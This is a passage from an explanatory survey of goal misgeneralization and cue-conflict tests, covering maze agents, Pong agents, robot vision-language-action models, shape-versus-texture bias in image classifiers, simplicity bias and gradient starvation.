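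Using regret also steers the adversary away from unsolvable mazes, which have zero regret because no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that simply looked for levels with low scores. In their maze with cheese in the corner, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable, compared with 18% in the ordinary supply. Agents learned little from the unsolvable levels.

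Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the approach in three grid games where the agent was a mouse. In the first game, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and reaching either the cheese or the dish ended the episode. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. The researchers varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

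They then scored each agent twice on distinguishing levels, once by the true reward and once by a proxy reward that they had not used in training. The mouse earned proxy reward for reaching the corner or the dish. In keys and chests, they measured the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, since it can't use more than three. Comparing the two scores helps to distinguish an agent that learned the wrong goal from one that lost its skill.

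| True return | Proxy return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| Low | High | The agent pursues the proxy |
| Low | Low | The agent has lost its skill, or the levels are unsolvable |
| High | High | The agent pursues both, or the levels do not separate them |

Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. When distinguishing levels were rare in that mixture, agents had low true return and high proxy return. They still did well on non-distinguishing levels, so their skills were intact. They stopped misgeneralizing when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys games, or about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun does not apply to every game.

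The regret-based methods needed fewer contrary levels. In the corner game, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were contrary, and some did so at lower proportions. The strongest method combined an adversary that could edit levels with an exact calculation of the best achievable score. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero proportion Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. At zero, it had no contrary levels to find, but another version succeeded because its edits could create them.

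The best achievable score usually can't be calculated exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also estimated it from the highest score any agent had reached on the level during training. This worked poorly in keys and chests. Agents rarely reached a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low. This made the regret look small, and the adversary passed over the levels that mattered. With this estimate, the adversary that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

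How easily the agent could detect the proxy also mattered. The mouse saw the maze as a stack of grids. In the main dish experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one grid to mark the cheese and six identical grids to mark the dish, to encourage agents to follow the dish. With only one dish grid, all the methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding more dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

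Longer training helped less than better-chosen levels. In the dish game, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained the ordinary way gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower proportions, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

An agent with a good average score can also fail in particular cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each of the corner game's training conditions in 122 copies of the same maze, each with the cheese in a different square. Some otherwise successful agents failed to collect the cheese when it was in certain squares.

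None of this requires the designers to know the proxy in advance, but they must be able to train the agent in distinguishing levels and reward it correctly there, which may be difficult outside a simulator. All these agents trained on a mix of the two kinds of level, whereas Brown and Young trained maze agents in two stages.

### A colour preference that was mostly about one channel

In Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment, agents seemed to rely more on colour than on shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why, and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

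Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found that the agent often couldn't see the objects. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before passing it to the agent, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. Some agents may therefore have ignored the red line because they couldn't see it. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow. The researchers redrew the objects in pure colours and used a 5 × 5 maze without dead ends, so that neither object could block the only route to the other. The first agent trained in this maze still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

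Next they estimated how often an agent with a complete preference would reach its preferred object first. They tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that pursues only gems should therefore reach the gem first in about 80% of mazes, and an experimenter who expected 100% would underestimate its preference. They measured competence by episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took about 96.

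Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to find the yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several were just as skilled and had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Neither "go to yellow things" nor "go to lines" could explain this pattern.

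The explanation lies in how computers store colour. An image reaches the agent as three separate grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. Against a black background, the objects look like this in the red and green channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
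| Red line | Line | Line absent |
| Green line | Line absent | Line |

Given a choice between the red line and the gem, an agent that has learned to find its goal in the green channel goes to the gem because it can't see the line. Given a choice between the green line and the gem, it can see both, but it would go to the line, which looks exactly like the training goal in that channel. The same agent would seem to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second.

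Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this explanation with 100 new agents trained and tested on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Agents that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as expected if the choice of channel explains the original result. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

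That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. The agents that preferred the red line also lost some skill, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse might be responsible.

The differences among agents are too large to be noise in the tests, because with 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of a preference score is at most about 1.6 percentage points. The agents were trained the same way except for their seeds, which set their starting weights and training mazes.

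Some seeds produced very unusual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another of the 512 did worse than random movement whenever both objects were lines in a single pure colour. If a certain kind of agent appears once in 500 training runs, a researcher has about a 1% chance of seeing one after training five agents and about an 18% chance after training 100.

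### Measuring what an agent will give up

A conflict test at fixed distances shows which cue the agent follows but not how much it values the other one. An agent that usually heads for the corner might ignore cheese completely, or it might take cheese whenever the detour is short. Researchers working on shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning can leave an agent with several drives that different situations activate, proposed offering several proxies at once and varying the distance to each. If the agent makes a detour for one proxy at the expense of another, and its choice changes with the distances, it values both to some degree. It should never make a detour for a proxy that it doesn't value.

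Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches either the cheese or the corner, and the agent values a reward 10% less for each step it has to wait. If it switches from the cheese to the corner when the cheese is six steps further away than the corner, it values the cheese about 1.9 times as much as the corner, since 1/0.9⁶ is 1.88. If it discounts by only 1% per step, the same switch implies a ratio of 1.06. The switching point therefore shows that both the cheese and the corner matter to the agent, but the experimenter can calculate their relative value only if they know how the agent discounts delayed rewards.

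The test also needs a control for accidental contact, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agent often stepped on an object it couldn't see. An experimenter could use the same locations for an object that never predicted reward and count how often the agent reaches it.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) contains something close to a detour test. The agent had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In most new mazes, the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at what the paper calls the decision square. The researchers recorded whether the agent reached the cheese, along with the distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square. They left out mazes with the cheese in the 5 × 5 region at the top right, partly because the cheese would probably be only a few steps from the decision square. The distances varied by chance and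 tended to change together, so moving only the cheese within one fixed maze would separate their effects better.

In the full version of the Procgen game Heist, an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and open the matching locks to reach a gem. The experimenter tested an agent that had learned to do this by removing the locks and putting each object in a separate arm of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could now go straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first about 93% of the time. It may have valued the blue key itself, or it may only have learned a fixed order, since no other order had been rewarded in training.

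The experimenter also changed the network's internal activity while the agent was playing. Adding the same constant to every unit in a late convolutional layer made the agent collect the green key first in up to 94% of trials, and subtracting a constant made it go for the red key first in up to 52%. The agent could still reach other targets, so its preference for blue did not come from a lack of skill. Most of these results come from a single saved copy of one small network. The agent also more often collected nothing when the changes were extreme.

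### Newer tests on game-playing agents and robots

Recent conflict tests on the Atari game Pong show that it can be hard to tell a cue from a goal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that easily beat its opponent in the normal game but couldn't return the ball when the opponent was hidden. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the agent may have been using the paddle's height to judge the ball's height. Maps of which parts of the screen affected the agent's decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that it was aiming the ball past its opponent.

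*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced a version of Pong in which the opponent stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This makes the opponent's paddle and the ball give different information, whereas hiding the paddle only removes a cue. The paper reports that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. An agent that misses the ball in this version has lost its skill at Pong, but it may still be good at staying level with the other paddle. The test shows which cue the agent uses but not which goal it learned, because "return the ball, and use the paddle to find it" and "stay level with the paddle" predict the same movements.

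*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeated the test of a fixed goal position with a decision tree policy, whose rules a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid, with patches of lava in fixed places. The test moved both. Further training in randomized grids produced a policy that solved them and was still readable.

Researchers have also run conflict tests on vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. These models learn from recorded demonstrations instead of reward, so they aren't reinforcement learning agents, but their training can tie a task to a scene in much the same way. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave three models new instructions in familiar simulated scenes. They separately recorded how often the gripper touched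 the requested object and the object from the original task. The figures were 4.7% and 83.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, and 30.8% and 65.6% for π0.5, the best of the three.

Fang and colleagues then removed the original object from one set of scenes. The models touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%. Much of the failure therefore came from competition between the objects. But even without the original object, the models failed to touch the requested one in more than a third of trials, so they may also have lacked skill at the new tasks.

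Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, needed two tests to identify the cue. They first swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models went almost exclusively to the requested object's training location, and π0.5 reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials. A model could have found the old location by recognizing the scene or by associating the object's name with a location. In the second test, the researchers left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. Three models went to the location used in the scene's original task. The other three, including π0.5 in most trials, went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes.

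Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of the conflict inside π0.5. In some trials, the moved object lay in a place that another task had used in training, so the model could have reached it by following a remembered location. Excluding those trials left 29 successes out of 200. When they stopped the instruction from influencing how the model processed the image, successes fell to 0. When they instead blocked the instruction's direct route to the robot's movements, successes rose to 64. The model could therefore use the image to find the object, but it often followed a remembered location instead. With every object in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 trials.

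## Conflict tests on image classifiers and their measurement errors

Researchers ran conflict tests on image classifiers several years before the tests on agents described above. The best-known one sets an object's shape against its texture, the fine pattern of its surface. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced it two years before Geirhos's experiment with stars and moons. Critics have since found errors in this test that could also distort tests on agents.

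The standard image classifiers at the time were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image for small patterns and combine them over many layers. Researchers usually trained them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many believed that CNNs assembled edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Others suspected that the small patterns were enough, so that a patch of fur could identify a cat. Ordinary photographs couldn't settle the question because they contain both whole shapes and small patterns. Outline drawings contain only shape, but CNNs trained on photographs perform poorly on any unfamiliar kind of image, so a failure on drawings would be hard to interpret.

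### The test of shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles. The photographs covered 16 categories, and they kept only those that all four of their CNNs classified correctly. They then combined objects and textures by style transfer, which makes one picture's local patterns resemble another's while preserving its general layout. One result was a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 pictures this way and excluded the 80 whose shape and texture belonged to the same category from the analysis.

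Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on an icon for one of the 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The CNNs classified the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues scored everyone by the formula

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which ignores any answer that matches neither cue.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
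|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The researchers next trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicated the category, and the network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. A CNN that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the restyled ones. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs favour texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet, not because of their architecture. They also concluded that learning shape makes a network more robust, since the one trained on restyled pictures coped better with most kinds of distortion.

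*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) applied a version of the conflict test and again found that standard classifiers favoured texture, while classifiers trained with language guidance shifted towards shape.

### Pictures in which one cue is hard to see

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that an apparent preference can come from how the pictures are made. Style transfer defines shape and texture by the internal features of a neural network, which may not match what people mean by those words. When Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy category by category, accuracy at naming the shape in the conflict pictures correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. Accuracy at naming the texture also correlated with accuracy on pictures that contained only shape, which suggests that the texture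 cues contained some shape information.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture includes colour and pieces of outline. It also fills both the object and the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. This objection fits one of Geirhos and colleagues' own controls, in which they cut textures to the outline of an object, left the background white, and found a weaker texture bias in the CNNs.

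Blending can also hide a cue that was obvious in the original photograph. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, an elephant-skin texture hides the shape of a keyboard. They asked 22 people to name both cues in the conflict pictures, and the participants identified the shape 78% of the time on average and the texture only 42% of the time. This casts doubt on another of Geirhos and colleagues' controls, in which people still often chose the shape when told to choose the texture. Geirhos and colleagues inferred that people find shape very difficult to ignore, but the participants may have been unable to recognize many of the textures. Burgert and colleagues also point out that the response icons were silhouettes, which could have steered uncertain people towards shape.

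A classifier with no preference between shape and texture can still score as texture-biased if it recognizes texture more often. Suppose it recognizes the texture in 80% of pictures and the shape in 40%, independently of each other, and picks at random when it recognizes both. In 100 pictures, it recognizes only the texture in 48, only the shape in 8, both in 32 and neither in 12. It splits the 32 pictures with both cues evenly, because it has no preference. If its answers for the 12 pictures with neither cue match neither the shape nor the texture, it gives 64 texture answers and 24 shape answers in total. Its shape bias is then 24/88, or 27%, which is close to ResNet-50's score.

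### What the score leaves out

Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second recognizes ten times as much. A network's shape bias can also rise without any improvement on shape if it gets worse at recognizing texture.

This seems to happen with adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered slightly to fool it. One ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 74% on the original test, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues then tested both networks on pictures that contained only one cue, with scores from 0 to 1. The adversarially trained network was worse at recognizing both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57).

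Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of computer-generated pictures. The two pictures in each pair arrange the same 16 square pieces into different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores only if it recognizes both objects, so it can't gain by becoming less sensitive to texture. Training on painted pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The rise from 22% to 81% that Geirhos and colleagues reported may therefore reflect weaker use of texture more than better recognition of shape.

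The original test also restricts the answers. A CNN trained on ImageNet ranks 1,000 categories, but the test counts only those that fall under its own 16 broader categories. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose first three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog. Rabbit isn't on the list, so the test records "cat", and the network may get credit for a shape it didn't recognize. With all categories allowed, CNNs' first guesses matched the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, on average, so about three quarters matched neither. With restricted answers, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Shape bias can change much less. For ResNet-50, restricting the answers raised it only from just under 20% to 22%.

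Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The shape pictures are white outlines on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside the object. For each picture, the network ranks all the ImageNet categories and scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct one, so ranking it second scores 1/2. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures.

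People recognized 99% of these shapes and 87% of these textures. Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because each new picture contains only one cue, so people no longer had to separate two blended cues. CNNs' first guesses were correct for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. When Kim and colleagues divided ResNet-50's texture sensitivity by the sum of its shape and texture sensitivities, its texture preference was about 0.5, compared with 0.77 on the original test.

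But the new pictures contain no conflict, so they measure only how well a network recognizes each cue alone. A network that recognizes shape and texture equally well might still follow texture whenever the two disagree. The result also depends on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, their test no longer detected the effect of training methods designed to promote the use of shape.

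### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues chose to weaken one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They altered 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names or pressing a button marked "not clear".

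| Accuracy kept after weakening | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. This conclusion rests on the column for local shape, since the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy without texture than without overall shape. Shuffling removes shape but also adds a grid of artificial edges. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from an 8 × 8 shuffle over otherwise intact pictures. The lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 54%, although they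 also interrupted some real outlines. The full shuffle reduced it to 7%, so the lines account for much of the loss but far from all of it.

The same method gave different results for other kinds of images. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. So even a correct result for ImageNet would not hold for CNNs in general.

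Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that nobody knows whether a given amount of shuffling does as much damage as a given amount of smoothing. A network might lose more accuracy without shape only because the experimenter removed more shape. They estimate the damage without using the networks under test. A fixed set of measurements describes each picture, and a statistical method finds the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged pictures. They then calculate

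J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J for the altered pictures / J for the original pictures

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the picture and shape by warping it on a grid, each at many strengths. They then compared accuracy where the damage was equal. All five of their CNNs kept less accuracy under blurring. This suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

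Calibration is probably not the only reason for the reversal, since Jiang and colleagues also changed the methods of removal. At one typical pair of settings, before any matching, four of the five CNNs did worse on blurred pictures than on warped ones. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under warping. Blurring also damages shape, and it reduced one measure of how well edges were preserved to 57% of its original value. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore come from damage to shape. In both studies, removing colour did the least harm to these classifiers, but whether shape or texture matters more still depends on how the experimenter removes them.

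### Cue dominance and cue reliance

Conflict tests measure cue dominance, meaning which cue decides the choice when cues disagree. Suppression tests measure cue reliance, meaning how much ordinary performance drops when a cue is removed. Jiang and colleagues point out that a network can favour texture in a conflict test and depend more on shape in a suppression test without contradiction.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from elephants in 100 photographs. The shape is clear in all of them, but the texture is clear in only 40, because the animals in the other 60 are too far away. The classifier uses texture when it is clear and shape when it isn't.

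| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Both cues are clear and disagree | Follows texture every time |
| The 100 photographs with texture removed | 100 correct, all from shape |
| The 100 photographs with shape removed | 70 correct, 40 from texture and 30 by guessing |

The classifier always follows texture when the cues conflict, yet removing texture doesn't reduce the number of correct answers, while removing shape reduces it by 30. If the texture were clear in all 100 photographs, removing either cue would make no difference, because the other would always be available. A suppression test would then show no reliance on either cue, even though the classifier would still follow texture in every conflict.

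The same could happen to an agent trained on cues that always agree. Suppose the company paints both boxes grey and the robot still brings the left-hand one. The robot can choose a box without relying on colour, but it might still choose the red box when colour and position disagree.

### Checks for tests on agents

Before setting two cues against each other, an experimenter should test the agent on each cue alone. The company could test colour by stacking a red box on a blue one, so that neither is on the left, and test position by putting two boxes of the same colour side by side. If the robot chooses reliably in both tests, it can use either cue, and a conflict between them will be easier to interpret. If it chooses at random between the stacked boxes, it may be unable to see the colours, or it may see them but have learned nothing about them. Training another robot of the same design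 in rooms where only colour identifies the correct box would help show which. The company should also look at the images as the robot receives them, since one colour channel explained much of the maze agents' apparent preference for colour.

If one cue is harder to see, the experimenter can make it clearer or allow for the difference in the analysis. Xie and Alanwar (2026) took the second approach in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, which tested six models that take both pictures and text. Each model estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from a blurred picture and a sentence that gave a range. They first measured each model's errors with each cue alone, then calculated how much weight an ideal observer with those errors would give each cue. In the simplest case, where the errors are independent and normally distributed, each cue's weight is proportional to 1/error².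 If the typical error is 0.1 from the picture and 0.2 from the sentence, the picture should get 80% of the weight.

All six models gave the picture more weight when the ideal observer would, but their weights changed only 11% to 82% as much as the ideal observer's. A model that mostly follows the text may therefore be responding sensibly to a poor picture, and only single-cue tests can show how much of its preference the picture's quality doesn't explain.

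The test also needs a category for choices that follow neither cue. Xie and Alanwar put the robot model π0.5 in a familiar simulated scene and instructed it to do a different task from the one it had learned there. It completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The formula for shape bias would discard the last group and give the instruction a score of 48%. That score would suggest a competent robot with no strong preference, although the robot often completed neither task.

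Some choices match a cue by accident. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of trials. With gibberish or no instruction, it still completed the assigned task in 10% to 13% of trials, because it fell back on a default action, such as turning on the stove, which was sometimes correct. Running the test with an unreadable cue shows how many matches to expect from an agent that isn't using the cue.

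The experimenter should report the share of all trials in which the agent follows each cue, along with its success with each cue alone. Even then, averages can hide different strategies. In the ruler experiment, between 39% and 78% of the models' answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model with an average weight of 0.3 on the picture had therefore often given the sentence's midpoint in most trials and read the picture in the others.

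## Which of two equally good cues a network learns

A conflict test shows which cue a trained network follows, but not whether that cue kept the network from learning another. The overshadowing design can show this by comparing networks trained on both cues with networks trained on one.

In the box-fetching example, the company would train some robots in the usual rooms and others in rooms where the red box is on the left only half the time. It would then test both groups in rooms where position is no help. If only the second group reliably finds the red box, position has overshadowed colour.

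When experimenters remove one of the cues, they have to put something in its place in the network's input. They often use the cue's value from another example, chosen at random, so that it no longer helps predict the answer.

A control group trained on the weak cue alone matters as much here as it did with rats. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, studied simple rules by which some language-model designs store associations while they read. After training on a strong and a weak cue together, every rule stored less about the weak cue than the strong one, roughly in proportion to salience. But some of these rules have no error term, so what they store about one cue doesn't depend on the others. They would have stored just as little about the weak cue if it had appeared alone.

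### Experiments with a single-cue control

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran the comparison with this control in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each example in their artificial data contained 50 cues, any one of which was enough to classify it. One cue was simple, because a single cut-off separated the two classes. The other 49 were complex, because the classes alternated in five bands along each cue and a network needed four cut-offs to separate them.

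When the researchers randomized the simple cue, the trained networks' accuracy fell to chance. Randomizing all the complex cues changed nothing, not even the numerical scores behind the networks' answers. If these networks had learned even a little about the complex cues, those scores should have changed.

The researchers then removed the simple cue and trained networks on the same number of examples. These networks classified perfectly using the complex cues, so the simple cue had completely overshadowed the complex ones. It still did so when there were 249 complex cues and only one simple cue. Similarly, when pictures joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

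This tendency of standard training to find simple solutions is called simplicity bias. Other well-known demonstrations have weaker controls. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on objects with two cues that each gave the label, either colour and shape or shape and texture. They measured how accurately a linear readout could recover each cue from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture.

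The study mainly compared trained networks with untrained ones. In some layers, shape was harder to recover after training on colour and shape together than before any training. The study also included networks trained to name one cue while the others varied independently, but it used fewer images for these and reported them separately. The readout shows what information a network contains, which may differ from what the network uses to choose.

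In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each gave the label, then tested them on pictures that mixed the cues in new combinations. All three followed colour almost every time. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These rankings held across 10 sets of starting weights. The networks relied on size when the researchers left colour out, and on gender when they left ethnicity out.

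Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks to use the less preferred cues, which shows that the networks could learn them. But those networks were trained on every combination of cues, so their training pictures were more varied than the main group's, and they are not a matched control.

### Trading reliability against ease

A network may learn one cue instead of another because it is more reliable or because it is easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties predictivity and availability. A cue's predictivity is how often it agrees with the correct answer in the training data, and its availability is how easily a given network can extract it from the input. Availability therefore depends on the network as well as the cue.

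They varied the two separately in artificial data. Each example started as two hidden numbers, one for each cue, and the sign of each number usually matched the class. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor and spread it across the same 100 inputs. A larger factor makes the inputs vary more with the cue but adds no information about the class, so an ideal classifier would ignore the factor.

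In one experiment, the harder cue matched the class 90% of the time and the easier one 85%. Given how the two cues were correlated, the best possible classifier would put about two and a half times as much weight on the harder cue as on the easier one. But when the easier cue was amplified 64 times as much as the harder one, networks relied on it more than that classifier would, and deeper networks overused it more. With enough amplification, networks could rely more on the easier cue than on the harder one, even though it was less reliable.

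Hermann and colleagues also proved, for very wide networks with two layers, that linear networks have no such bias. With the common ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of

amplification × μ

where μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. By this formula, 1.24 times the amplification would be enough to make the less reliable cue more influential. A cue that was right only 60% of the time would need about five times. The proof uses several approximations, and the two sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivatives, so it gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

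The bias also appeared in images. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class, a standard image classifier relied too much on the larger shape, even if its colour was less reliable. The researchers compared all these networks with an ideal classifier rather than with networks trained on one cue, so their results show that the networks relied too much on the easier cue, but not how well they would have learned the harder one by itself.

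Hermann and Lampinen tested when networks would switch from a hard cue to an easy one in a task with strings of 32 bits. Half the bits carried the easy cue, which one layer could extract, and the other half carried the hard cue, which required combining bits. The hard cue was right 90% of the time throughout, while the easy cue's accuracy varied. Networks relied on the hard cue when the easy cue predicted poorly, but they already preferred the easy cue when it was right only 80% of the time.

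In one experiment by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, networks used only a simple cue that could correctly classify at most 95% of examples, even though each complex cue could classify them all. These networks scored about 95% on new examples, whereas networks trained without the simple cue scored 100%. The networks that used the simple cue scored at least 98% on their training examples, more than that cue alone allows, so they had apparently memorized some of the exceptions instead of learning a complex cue.

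### How one cue can starve another

Simplicity bias describes what networks learn without explaining how it happens. One possible mechanism is gradient starvation. Suppose that a linear network has two cues, A and B, which always point to the correct answer, and that it scores each example by

score = a × w(A) + b × w(B)

where a and b are the strengths of the cues, w(A) and w(B) are the weights that the network learns, and a higher score means more confidence in the correct answer. Classifiers usually train by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is

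loss = log(1 + exp(−score))

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss. For B, this gives

change in w(B) = learning rate × b / (1 + exp(score))

The last term contains the total score, whichever cue produced it. Once A has made the score high, B's weight hardly changes.

| Total score for the correct answer | 1 / (1 + exp(score)) |
|---|---|
| 0, at the start of training | 0.50 |
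| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| −5, when A points to the wrong answer | 0.99 |

If a is 2, b is 1 and both weights start at zero, A always contributes four times as much to the score as B. When the score reaches 5, A contributes 4 and B contributes 1. If the network were trained on B alone to the same score, B would contribute all 5. This reduction in B's contribution when it is trained alongside A is called overshadowing.

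*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which a cue that appears in every example slows learning about a cue that appears in only some. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues broadened the term in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), where one cue starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network when two cues differ in strength and occur together in some examples.

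In one experiment, networks had to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75%. Ordinary networks scored 23.7% on the test examples, while networks trained and tested on grey digits scored 73.0%.

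The grey digits are a single-cue control, but the difference between the two scores may reflect more than overshadowing. The first group was tested with misleading colours, so a network in it could have scored badly even if it had learned shape well.

The researchers then added a penalty on large scores, which they call spectral decoupling. It keeps the network from becoming very confident from one cue alone, so some gradient remains for the others. With this penalty, accuracy on the misleading colours rose to 68.4%. The new networks still used colour, since on blank pictures that contained only a misleading colour they scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary networks. But they had also learned shape, and usually answered by shape when the two cues disagreed. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using results from the test conditions, which designers often can't do.

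### Where the likeness to conditioning ends

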